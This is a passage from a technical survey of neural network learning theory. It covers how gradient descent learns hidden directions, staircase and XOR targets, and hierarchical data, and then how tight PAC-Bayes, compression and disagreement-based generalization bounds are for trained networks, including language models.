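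*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) covers deeper networks. It sorts different ways of scaling the initial weights and step sizes with the width into those that lead to a fixed kernel and those that allow feature learning. The standard scaling leads to a fixed kernel. The maximal-update scaling lets every layer's features change as much as possible without making the output diverge. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends both kinds of limit to general architectures and adaptive optimisers. These theorems describe what an extremely wide network computes after a given number of steps, but they do not show that its error is small, which still requires analysing a particular target.

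### Finding one hidden direction

The best-studied target function depends on the input only along a single direction. The input $x$ has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and the label is $y=g(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$, where $\theta$ is an unknown unit vector. Since $\theta$ has $d$ unknown coordinates, any method needs on the order of $d$ examples.

How fast gradient descent finds $\theta$ depends on $g$. We can write $g$ as a constant plus a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on, which are uncorrelated when $z$ is standard normal. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the information exponent $k$, which is the lowest degree in this sum. For example, $z^3-3z$ has exponent 3, but $z^3$ has exponent 1 because it equals $(z^3-3z)+3z$, which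 contains a linear Hermite term.

Ben Arous and colleagues train a single unit with activation $g$ and weights $w$ of length 1, on a new example at each step. The expected loss depends only on the overlap $\kappa=\langle w,\theta\rangle$. For the cubic Hermite polynomial, scaled to have variance 1, the expected squared error with noiseless labels is $2(1-\kappa^3)$. At a random start, the overlap has size about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.1 for $d=100$. For odd $k$ it must also be positive, as it is in half of random starts. The slope of the loss is −0.06 at an overlap of 0.1 and −6 near the solution, so training starts where the loss is almost flat.

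Ignoring constants, a step of size $\delta/d$ increases the overlap by about $\delta\kappa^{k-1}/d$. For $k=3$ and $d=100$, going from an overlap of 0.1 to a sizeable one takes about $1{,}000/\delta$ steps, or 1,000 steps with $\delta=1$. But each step also adds a random error, because a single example gives only a noisy estimate of the slope. After $T$ steps these errors add up to about $\delta\sqrt T/d$, which is 0.32 after 1,000 steps, larger than the initial overlap of 0.1. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.1 lowers the accumulated error to 0.1 but takes 10,000 steps. The same calculation for any $k\ge3$ gives about $d^{k-1}$ examples.

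Ben Arous and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that the overlap stays near zero with far fewer examples, provided the step size is within certain limits. The required number is about $d$ for $k=1$ and about $d\log d$ for $k=2$. Their version of SGD rescales the weights to length 1 after every step. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves the corresponding lower bound for ordinary SGD.

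Reaching a sizeable overlap takes nearly all the examples. After that, about $d$ more are enough, whatever the value of $k$. In an experiment with 3,000 coordinates, Ben Arous and colleagues trained on 90 million examples of the cubic Hermite target, and most of them were used to reach that overlap. 1.5 million examples were plenty when training started from an overlap of 0.5.

Training on one new example per step is online learning, so the search also adds to the regret. While the learned direction has almost no overlap with the true one, its expected squared error is about 2 higher than the true direction's. Over a search of 10,000 rounds, the regret reaches about 20,000. A search of this order is unavoidable for every step size the lower bound covers.

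A fixed kernel does worse. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) recall in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that a kernel which treats all directions alike needs about $d^q$ examples to learn a polynomial of degree $q$, even if the polynomial depends on only one direction. The table compares the methods on the cubic Hermite target, omitting constants and logarithms.

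| Method | Examples needed | With $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| One-pass SGD | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| One-pass SGD on a smoothed loss | $d^{3/2}$ | 1,000 |
| Least that any method needs | $d$ | 100 |

*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) shows that one-pass SGD on a smoothed loss needs only about $d^{k/2}$ examples. This matches a lower bound for algorithms that use the labels only through noisy averages of the label times a function of the input. Parities were hard to learn from the same kind of average.

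The information exponent is a useful guide to how well SGD does only when the inputs arrive independently. It no longer predicts SGD's performance when the learner chooses the inputs, according to *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026).

### Using the same examples twice

The $d^{k/2}$ bound seemed to apply to gradient descent in general, because the average gradient of the squared loss depends on the labels only through such correlations. But two steps on the same example can escape it. Suppose a unit with activation $\sigma$ starts at $w=0$. Keeping only the part of the gradient that involves the label, and leaving out a factor of 2, the first step moves the weights to $\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x$. The second step then adds

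$$\eta\, y\,\sigma'\big(\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|^2\,y\big)\,x.$$

The label now appears inside $\sigma'$ as well, so the update contains terms in $y^2$, $y^3$ and higher powers. If $y=z^3-3z$ with $z=\langle\theta,x\rangle$, for example, the average of $yz$ is 0 but the average of $y^3z$ is 324. The average of $y^3x$ therefore points towards $\theta$, as if the information exponent were 1.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) proves that two gradient steps on the same batch of order $d$ examples can give an overlap that does not shrink as $d$ grows. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could lower the number of examples only to about $d^{k/2}$. In a simulation with 5,000 coordinates and a batch of 15,000 examples, reusing the batch found the direction for the cubic Hermite polynomial in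 two steps, whereas training on fresh batches learned nothing. Neither method found the direction for the Hermite polynomial of degree 4. That polynomial is even, so it gives $z$ and $-z$ the same label, and no transformation of the label can correlate with $z$.

A sizeable overlap doesn't guarantee a small error. Lee and colleagues prove that a network can reach a small error on any polynomial $g$, including even polynomials, with about $d$ times a power of $\log d$ examples. Their analysis replaces $k$ with the generative exponent, which is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. This exponent is at most 2 for polynomials. Some other functions have a generative exponent $p\ge 3$, and the method needs about $d^{p-1}$ examples for these.

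The training algorithm in the theorem is designed for this problem. It draws a new batch every two steps, mixes the new weights with earlier ones, and gives each unit a polynomial activation with random coefficients. It trains the first layer before the second. Near-linear growth in $d$ also doesn't imply a small number of examples. For error level $\varepsilon$, the bound is of order

$$C(q)\,\big(d\,\varepsilon^{-2}+\varepsilon^{-8}\big),$$

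times logarithms, where $C(q)$ grows exponentially with the degree of $g$. At $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the second term alone is 100 million. In an experiment with more ordinary training, a ReLU network with 1,024 units learned the cubic Hermite target by repeatedly using one batch, whose required size grew roughly in proportion to $d$.

Reuse helps only if the step size is large enough. If $\eta\|x\|^2$ is tiny, the argument of $\sigma'$ hardly changes between the two steps, and the higher powers of $y$ have almost no effect. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that the learning rate can determine which of the two exponents sets the number of examples needed. Reuse can also help without lowering the exponent. For a quadratic target, transforming the label can't lower the exponent below 2, but *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds that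 full-batch training still needs fewer than the $d\log d$ examples that one-pass SGD needs.

### Learning a target one step at a time

When a target depends on several hidden variables, an easy part can help the network learn a harder one. Suppose the input is $d$ random bits coded as +1 or −1, and compare two targets that depend on the same four unknown positions:

$$z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

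A fixed kernel needs at least about $d^4$ examples to learn either the staircase function, which starts with the terms $z_1$, $z_1z_2$ and $z_1z_2z_3$, or the product of four bits. For $d=100$, that is 100 million examples. One-pass SGD takes about $d$ steps to learn the staircase, or 100, but about $d^3$ to learn the product, or a million. The product takes longer because, at a random start, it changes the weight on each relevant bit at a rate of order $d^{-3/2}$, or 0.001, while the staircase's first term changes the weight on $z_1$ at a rate of order 1. Once the network uses $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ makes $z_2$ easy to find, and then $z_1z_2z_3$ does the same for $z_3$.

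Abbe and colleagues measure this structure by the leap $\ell$, the largest number of new variables that any term of the target introduces when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. They conjecture that one-pass SGD takes about $d^{\max(\ell-1,\,1)}$ steps. At $d=100$, a product of six bits would take about $10^{10}$ steps, but adding the product of the first three bits to the target would reduce this to about $10^4$.

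Their experiment with $d=100$ and 300 hidden units used the target

$$z_1+z_1\cdots z_5+z_1\cdots z_9+z_1\cdots z_{14}.$$

The loss fell in stages. The network learned the first term after roughly $d$ steps, the next two after about $d^3$ steps each, and the last after about $d^4$. Between these drops the loss stayed almost constant because the weights were near a saddle point, where the gradient is close to zero but the loss can still fall in some direction.

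The proof covers less than the conjecture. It applies only to a particular class of targets with normally distributed inputs, and to networks with one hidden layer whose layers are trained separately and whose weights are projected after each step. It establishes the sequence of saddle points only when the jumps get larger as training proceeds. The conjecture must also exclude some exceptional coefficients. For example, $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_1z_2z_3$ has a leap of 1, but the equal coefficients of $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ create a symmetry that can prevent the network from learning it within about $d$ steps.

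Staircases also show a limitation of the mean-field equations. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) compared them with actual SGD on targets with missing steps. The equations stayed trapped at a saddle, while SGD escaped after about $d^2$ examples for $z_1+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ and about $d^{2.7}$ for $z_1+z_1z_2z_3z_4$. A real network starts with a small overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$ with each relevant variable, but in the mean-field limit this overlap is exactly zero. The approximation fails for exactly those targets that take much longer than $d$ steps to learn.

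### One large step size

For the product of just two bits, $y=x_1x_2$, also known as XOR, large steps can make learning extremely fast. Taheri and colleagues study the network

$$f(x;w)=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\langle w_r,x\rangle^2,$$

where half of the fixed output weights $a_r$ are +1 and half are −1. The loss is $-y f(x;w)$, and the step size equals the width $m$. On average, one step changes only the first two weights of each unit:

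$$w_{r,1}\to w_{r,1}+a_r w_{r,2},\qquad w_{r,2}\to w_{r,2}+a_r w_{r,1}.$$

If $a_r=+1$, the sum of these two weights doubles at each step and their difference disappears. The unit then responds strongly when the two bits are equal. If $a_r=-1$, the difference doubles instead, and the unit responds when the bits differ. With 1,024 input bits, the two relevant weights start at about 1/32, and ten doublings raise them to about 32. The other weights do not grow on average, so these two soon dominate.

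The theorem guarantees almost perfect accuracy after $\log d$ steps, compared with about $d^2$ steps in the lazy regime. The number of examples grows almost linearly with $d$, but each batch must contain $d\log^{14}d$ of them. For inputs of $d = 1{,}024$ bits, that is about $6\times10^{14}$ examples per batch, even with natural logarithms. The theorem's bound on the probability of failure also includes the term $e^{-m/16}$, where $m$ is the number of units, and this term is 29% for a network with 20 units. In experiments, a 20-unit network reached near-zero error with batches of only $6d$ examples.

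### Training at the edge of stability

Most convergence proofs assume steps small enough for the loss to fall at every step. If the curvature along the path is at most $S$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss by at least $\eta(1-\eta S/2)$ times the squared length of the gradient. This guaranteed decrease is positive only if $S<2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 210, a step multiplies the displacement from the bottom of a quadratic bowl by $1-0.01\times210=-1.1$, so the weights land on the other side of the bowl, 10% further from the bottom.

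Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that ordinary networks trained by full-batch gradient descent typically reach this limit. The largest curvature, which they call the sharpness, rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays close to it. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. They call this behaviour the edge of stability. A proof that requires $S<2/\eta$ throughout training can't cover networks trained this way.

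The sharpness $S$ stops rising because the oscillations push it down. Let $F$ be the training loss, and suppose the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction with variance $v$. The gradient averaged over the oscillation is approximately $\nabla F+\tfrac12 v\,\nabla S$, and the extra term moves the weights towards flatter regions. The oscillations grow and this effect strengthens when the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, and they die down when it falls below that value.

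In later work, Cohen and colleagues use this average to derive what they call a central flow,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\nabla F(w)-\tfrac12\,v(t)\,\nabla S(w),$$

which describes the smoothed path of the weights. At the edge, they choose $v(t)$ so that $S$ stays at $2/\eta$. The flow then follows the part of the downhill direction that leaves the sharpness unchanged, so the loss along the smoothed path falls steadily. In their experiments, the flow predicted the long-run path of real networks accurately. But the derivation is informal, and the flow does not by itself limit the final error on training data or new data.

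### Deeper networks

Few guarantees cover feature learning in networks with more than three layers. An early result by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang goes beyond two layers. However, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, count it among the results for the kernel regime. According to their survey, Allen-Zhu and Li later proved that three-layer networks can outperform kernels on compositions of two simpler functions, and that deep residual networks, in which connections skip over layers, can learn a class of deep quadratic functions. The second proof needs a highly specialised algorithm in which later layers help correct errors in earlier ones.

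Ren and colleagues prove that a deep convolutional network can learn data with a hidden tree structure. The label is a symbol that expands into $s$ new symbols, each of which expands into $s$ more, and so on for $L$ levels. The network's input is only the last level of symbols. If each symbol has $v$ possible expansions, about $v^L$ examples are enough. Ignoring constants, this is 64 examples for sequences of eight symbols, with $s=2$, $v=4$ and $L=3$. Shallow networks are thought to need about $v^{s^L}$, or 65,536, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

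The layers are trained one at a time, starting with the one closest to the input, each to predict the label from small groups of symbols. Groups that come from the same hidden symbol carry the same information about the label, so the layer learns to give them nearly the same output. The problem for the next layer is then the same, with one level fewer. This works only if different hidden symbols lead to different predictions. The architecture must match the tree's branching, and each group of symbols must have only one possible parent.

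*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves a similar result for residual networks when the labels themselves form a hierarchy. For example, "curved line" may be a simple function of the pixels, and "wheel" a simple function of labels like "curved line". If every training example comes with all its labels, SGD that trains one layer at a time can learn the whole hierarchy with polynomially many examples and steps, even if nobody specifies which labels are simpler. The hierarchy can be deep enough to represent any circuit of polynomial size. Some of these circuits compute cryptographic functions, which would probably be impossible to learn from the final label alone. The intermediate labels act like the lower terms of a staircase. Daniely acknowledges that training examples usually come with only one of their labels.

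### The regimes compared

In this table, only the lazy regime has a regret bound for arbitrary data sequences. The theorems on hidden directions, staircases, XOR and hierarchies assume independent examples and a target of the stated kind, so they are guarantees for the realisable setting. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Optimiser setting | What moves | Guarantee | Networks and data |
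|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy regime: small steps, large width | Each weight moves slightly; the kernel stays almost fixed | Regret and excess-risk bounds | Deep networks; arbitrary sequences for regret, mostly independent examples for excess risk |
| Mean-field limit, continuous training | The distribution of hidden units | A global minimum if training converges; no number of steps | One infinitely wide hidden layer; suitable starting distribution |
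| Maximal-update limit | Features in every layer | A description of the trained network's output; no general error bound | Infinitely wide networks of many architectures |
| One-pass SGD | One unit's direction | About $d^{k-1}$ examples for $k\ge3$, with a matching lower bound | One hidden direction; normally distributed inputs |
| SGD with reused batches | The first layer, then the second | Small error with about $d$ examples, for fixed accuracy | One hidden layer; polynomial of one hidden direction |
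| One-pass SGD on staircases | The first layer finds groups of variables in turn | About $d^{\max(\ell-1,1)}$ steps | One hidden layer; a restricted class of targets with normal inputs |
| Minibatch SGD with step size $m$ | The first layer | About $\log d$ steps and $d$ examples | One hidden layer with quadratic activation; XOR |
| Full-batch descent at the edge of stability | All weights, with oscillations | No general error bound; the central flow predicts the smoothed path | Ordinary networks, in experiments |
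| Gradient descent one layer at a time | Each layer in turn | About $v^L$ examples | Deep convolutional networks; data with a hidden tree structure |
| SGD one layer at a time | Each layer in turn | Polynomially many examples and steps | Deep residual networks; a hierarchy of labels, all given in training |

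## How tight are the bounds computed for networks that have actually been trained?

The theorems on feature learning require tracking the weights through training, which theorists can do only for simple networks and data. Another approach is to bound the risk of the finished network using only its training error and a measure of its complexity, such as the number of bits needed to describe it. Since 2017, researchers have computed non-vacuous bounds of this kind for networks with far more weights than training examples. Most of these bounds apply to a compressed or randomised copy of the network.

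### A bound for randomised networks

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") concern randomised networks, which draw new weights from a probability distribution $Q$ for every prediction. The theorist fixes another distribution over weights, the prior $P$, before seeing the data, and may choose $Q$ afterwards. Let $\mathrm{Risk}(Q)$ be the average error rate on new data of networks drawn from $Q$, and $\widehat{\mathrm{Risk}}(Q)$ their average error rate on the $n$ training examples. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used the following version. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the examples, every $Q$ satisfies

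$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{Risk}}(Q)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Risk}(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the average of $\ln\big(Q(w)/P(w)\big)$ over weights $w$ drawn from $Q$. It is zero if $Q$ equals $P$ and grows as they move apart. On the left, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ is the same quantity for two coins that land heads with probabilities $q$ and $p$. It is never less than $2(q-p)^2$, which gives a looser but more readable version:

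$$\mathrm{Risk}(Q) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{Risk}}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

For any single network fixed in advance, the training error is rarely far from the risk. The same is therefore true on average over $P$, which doesn't depend on the data. To get from $P$ to $Q$, the proof uses an inequality that holds for every function $\varphi$ of the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\varphi}\big].$$

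If $\varphi$ is $n-1$ times the kl distance between a network's training error and its risk, the last term is at most $\ln(n/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Dividing by $n-1$ then gives the theorem.

Suppose $P$ and $Q$ start as the same normal distribution over a single weight, so the divergence is zero. Moving the centre of $Q$ by one standard deviation raises the divergence to 0.5, and halving the spread of $Q$ instead raises it to about 0.32. The bound is therefore low for a network whose weights stay close to the centre of the prior and can vary a good deal without causing many errors.

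### The first non-vacuous result

Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A network with one hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 weights had a test error of 1.8%. They then ran gradient descent on the bound itself, adjusting the centre of $Q$ and the spread of each weight. The prior was a normal distribution centred on the random starting weights.

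The resulting randomised network had a training error of 2.8%, a test error of 3.4% and a divergence of 5,144. The theorem limits its risk to 16.1%, while the looser square-root version gives about 24%. A network with 2.4 million weights had a bound of 22.3%, so the bound grew much more slowly than the number of weights. When the labels were random, the divergence was 201,131 and the bound was 135%, which is vacuous.

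The 16.1% bound applies only to the randomised network. The network that gradient descent originally found lies close to the centre of $Q$ and did better on the test set, but the theorem doesn't bound its error.

### Networks that need few bits

If $Q$ always picks the same network $h$, the divergence is simply $\ln(1/P(h))$. A prior that favours short descriptions, like the one in Solomonoff's predictor, makes this at most $\ell\ln 2+2\ln\ell$ for a network that can be described in $\ell$ bits. The weighted union bound then gives

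$$\mathrm{Risk}(h) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{Risk}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ell\ln 2+2\ln\ell+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Fewer than $2^{\ell+1}$ networks have descriptions of at most $\ell$ bits. If $\ell$ is small, there are so few of these networks that it is unlikely any of them fits thousands of examples by luck. With 50,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and a description of 3,000 bits, the bound on the error for new examples is about 14 percentage points above the training error.

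In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) obtained short descriptions by restricting training. They set all the weights to $\theta_0 + Aw$, where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $A$ is a fixed random table and $w$ is a much shorter list of numbers. Only $w$ changes during training, and anyone with the random seed can reconstruct the rest. They rounded each entry of $w$ to one of a few values and gave common values shorter codes. Their best network for MNIST, now with all ten digits as separate categories, could be described in 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits.

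The table gives their upper bounds on the error rate at 95% confidence. For the "pretrained" column, they started training from a network already trained on a different set of images, and the bound counts only the bits needed to describe the changes to that network. For the "data-dependent prior" column, they used part of the training set to choose the prior and computed the bound on the rest.

| Data | Random guessing | From random weights | Pretrained | Data-dependent prior |
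|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 digits | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST, 10 kinds of clothing | 90% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 99.9% | 93.5% | not applicable | 40.9% |

The bounds with data-dependent priors are by far the lowest, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that they explain little. Nearly all the learning happened while the prior was being chosen, and the network hardly changed afterwards, so the remaining training examples served as an ordinary test set.

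All these bounds apply to the compressed networks, which may be much worse than the ones people use. One compressed ImageNet network took up 46.3 kilobytes and had an error bound of 94.1%. With about 1.28 million training images, this size adds at most about 32 points to the bound, so most of the bound must come from the errors that the compressed network makes on its own training set. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), which reported the first non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet, had set a more useful goal of a 30-kilobyte network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy. The formula would limit that network's error to about 36%, close to its actual test error of 30%. Lotfi and colleagues came near this size, but with lower accuracy.

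Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless see compression as an explanation of why networks do well on new data. When they shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, networks that fitted the data were no longer compressible, and every bound rose to 100%. When they shuffled the pixels, convolutional networks, which are designed to exploit the arrangement of pixels, were no longer more compressible than plain ones. Stochastic and full-batch gradient descent gave almost the same bounds on MNIST, 11.55% and 11.20%, which suggests that the randomness of the stochastic version isn't essential.

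The bounds favour networks with fewer weights, although larger networks usually do better on new data. *Position* (2025) reports that the measured complexity barely changes as the training set grows, whereas a good measure should reflect how the learning problem changes with more data. It also argues that a bound based on a large training error may reflect the compression method more than the original network, whose training error is often near zero.

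### Language models

Compression bounds assume independent examples, but the words in a document depend on one another, so only whole documents can count as independent. A large language model has hundreds of times more weights than training documents. As Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) recount in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Lotfi and colleagues still obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for such models in 2024. They mixed a little uniform guessing into every prediction so that the log loss had a maximum. They also compressed the models more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded the models' performance.

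A second 2024 paper from the group used a different unit of data, replacing documents with tokens, the word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time. There are far more tokens than documents, but the guarantee is narrower. It limits the model's average loss on tokens redrawn from the true source at each position in the training text, with the preceding text held fixed. The bound doesn't require the tokens to be independent, because the difference between the actual loss and its expected value given the preceding text averages zero at every position.

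Finzi and colleagues tightened this bound. Let $N$ be the number of weights, $b$ the number of bits kept for each weight, $D$ the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of possible tokens. Apart from a negligible term, the complexity per token is

$$\mathcal{C}=\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2,$$

and the loss on redrawn tokens exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

$$\mathcal{C}\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}+\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}+\text{(extra loss from rounding the weights)}.$$

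Here $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies around the value that the model's own probabilities predict. The earlier bound grew with $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}\ln V$, which is larger than $\mathcal{C}\ln V$ when $\mathcal{C}$ is below 1.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate the bound with 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. With three bits per weight and 50,000 possible tokens, $\mathcal{C}$ is about 0.1. The four terms are about 1.1, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.7 in total, which they round to 1.8. The training loss is about 2, so the bound guarantees a loss below 4, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.7 (2 plus 1.7) to choosing among about 40.

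Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound for the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They left out the largest model because rounding its weights failed. The bound was lower for larger models. It applies to a rounded copy of each model with some uniform guessing mixed in. It doesn't cover whole new documents or text the model generates.

Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model contains from its loss during training. They added up the model's loss on each token before it had learned from that token, then subtracted the final model's total loss on the same tokens. The difference is in effect the model's regret against its own final weights. It grew roughly like $\sqrt N$, so the information per token falls as models and data grow together. For the Pythia models, counting the bits in the weights gave tighter bounds, but they project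 that the loss-based estimate would give tighter bounds beyond 20 to 30 billion weights. They don't explain why the training loss falls in a way that keeps this estimate small.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's loss by counting the features active inside it instead of its weights. For GPT-2 Small, the bound was 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For Gemma-2B, it was 13.60, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.43. Both bounds are non-vacuous because they are lower than the loss from guessing, but they are about twice the measured losses. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound was vacuous.

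### Certificates for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model for a particular task. A bound for the fine-tuned model needs to count only the bits that describe the adjustment, provided that the starting model doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* to prove a bound for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, after it was fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

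They first trained a "teacher" with many adjustable weights. They then trained a "student", the same base model with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, to imitate it. Rounding each of these numbers to one of five values reduced the description of the adjustment to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The bound depends only on the student's description and training accuracy, so the teacher's size doesn't affect it.

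A language model picks its words partly at random, which the basic compression bound doesn't allow for. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as an extra input, drawn before the model runs, so the answer is a fixed function of the question and those numbers. The ordinary argument then applies to both inputs.

For mathematics, the student took 7,726 bits to encode and there were 456,285 problems, which gives a compression term of 7.7 percentage points. Sampling only 64 answers per problem adds about 1 point, and estimating the training accuracy from 4,096 problems adds another 2.2, for a total of about 11. For database queries, with 2.5 million examples, the total is about 6 points. In all four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

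This certificate covers only the student, not the teacher, but the student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, so someone could deploy it. The certificate also relies on the base model not having been originally trained on the same problems, which is hard to check for public collections. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

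*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) certifies another kind of fine-tuning, which adds a classifier on top of a language model to recognise hate speech. On a small artificial data set, its bounds were consistently tighter than valid bounds based on uniform stability.

### Covering the original network

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an unmodified network $f$ by comparing it with a simpler network $h$ that already has a certificate. Wherever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too or the two networks disagree. Therefore

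$$\mathrm{Risk}(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{Risk}(h)+\Pr\big(f(x)\neq h(x)\big).$$

Fresh, unlabelled images are enough to estimate how often the original network and its compressed stand-in disagree. On CIFAR-10, the original network had a test error of 5.84%. The stand-in had a test error of 14.95% and a certified limit of 20.15%. Allowing for disagreement gave the original network a limit of 35.06%. On MNIST, the same method gave a limit of 3.45% for a network with a test error of 0.50%. An older bound based on the size of the weights gave a limit of about $4\times10^{21}$% on CIFAR-10.

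Bazinet and colleagues' lowest upper limits on the error were 1.79% for MNIST and 17.36% for CIFAR-10. They trained the stand-ins for these on a random part of the training data and tested them on the rest, so these too are essentially test-set results. For CIFAR-10, they set aside about 9,000 images to measure disagreement. If they had used the labels of those images to test the original network directly, they could have certified an error of at most about 6.4%.

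The method is more useful for checking that compression has not harmed accuracy. Bazinet and colleagues proved that storing each weight of two language models in four bits changed the models' error rates in classifying product reviews by no more than about two percentage points.

### What a test set can do

A held-out test set usually gives a much tighter guarantee than a training-set bound. With 10,000 fresh examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 0.015 above the test error. This margin doesn't depend on the number of weights, and it applies to the deployed network itself. For low error rates, an exact calculation is tighter. If a network makes 150 mistakes on 10,000 examples, its error rate is below about 1.8%, with 99% confidence. One of Dziugaite and Roy's networks had a test error of 1.5%, but the PAC-Bayes bound for its randomised version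 was 22.3%.

A training-set bound doesn't require setting examples aside, which is an advantage when labelled data are scarce. It also holds for every network in the class at once, so a developer can train many networks and choose the one with the lowest bound. A developer can also use a test set to choose among many networks. Testing 1,000 networks instead of one on the same 10,000 examples raises the margin only from 0.015 to 0.024, provided the developer fixes all the networks before seeing any test results.

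The more important advantage is that a compression bound helps explain why a network performs well on new data, whereas a test shows only that it does. The bound identifies a property of the network that guarantees this performance, but it doesn't show why gradient descent finds networks with that property. It therefore can't predict the outcome of the next training run any better than a test can. Neither method bounds regret or excess risk.

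Both methods assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose a network has a certified error rate of 2%, and then 10% of its inputs start coming from a source on which it always fails. Its error rate rises to 11.8%, although the certificate was correct. Zhu and colleagues give limits for students that move to a different domain, such as from mathematics to programming, but these are ordinary test-set bounds, which require checkable examples from the new domain. Nine of the twelve limits were above the base model's accuracy in the new domain.

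### Proofs about one fixed network

If the possible inputs and their probabilities are known exactly, a proof about a trained network can avoid statistical assumptions. Gross and colleagues (2024) studied this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that had learned to output the largest of $K$ numbers. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models. These had one layer and used only attention, the operation that lets a network weigh different parts of its input.

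The simplest proof is to run the network on every input and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the computation grows exponentially with $K$. With 64 possible numbers and $K=4$, there are about 16.8 million inputs, and with $K=10$ there are about $10^{18}$.

Understanding how the network works can shorten the proof. Suppose researchers think it attends mostly to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A program can then check how much more attention the larger number receives in each of the $64\times64=4{,}096$ pairs, and combine the results into a lower limit on accuracy over all inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this program as taking the network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returning a worst-case guarantee. A more faithful explanation allows a tighter limit or a shorter proof.

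A shorter proof usually gives a looser limit because it must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose ten small, seemingly random effects each change the right answer's score by up to 0.1 in either direction. They may largely cancel on most inputs, but a proof that treats them separately must allow for a total loss of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors as a key obstacle. They also made little progress in shortening the part of the proof that covers how the attended numbers affect the output.

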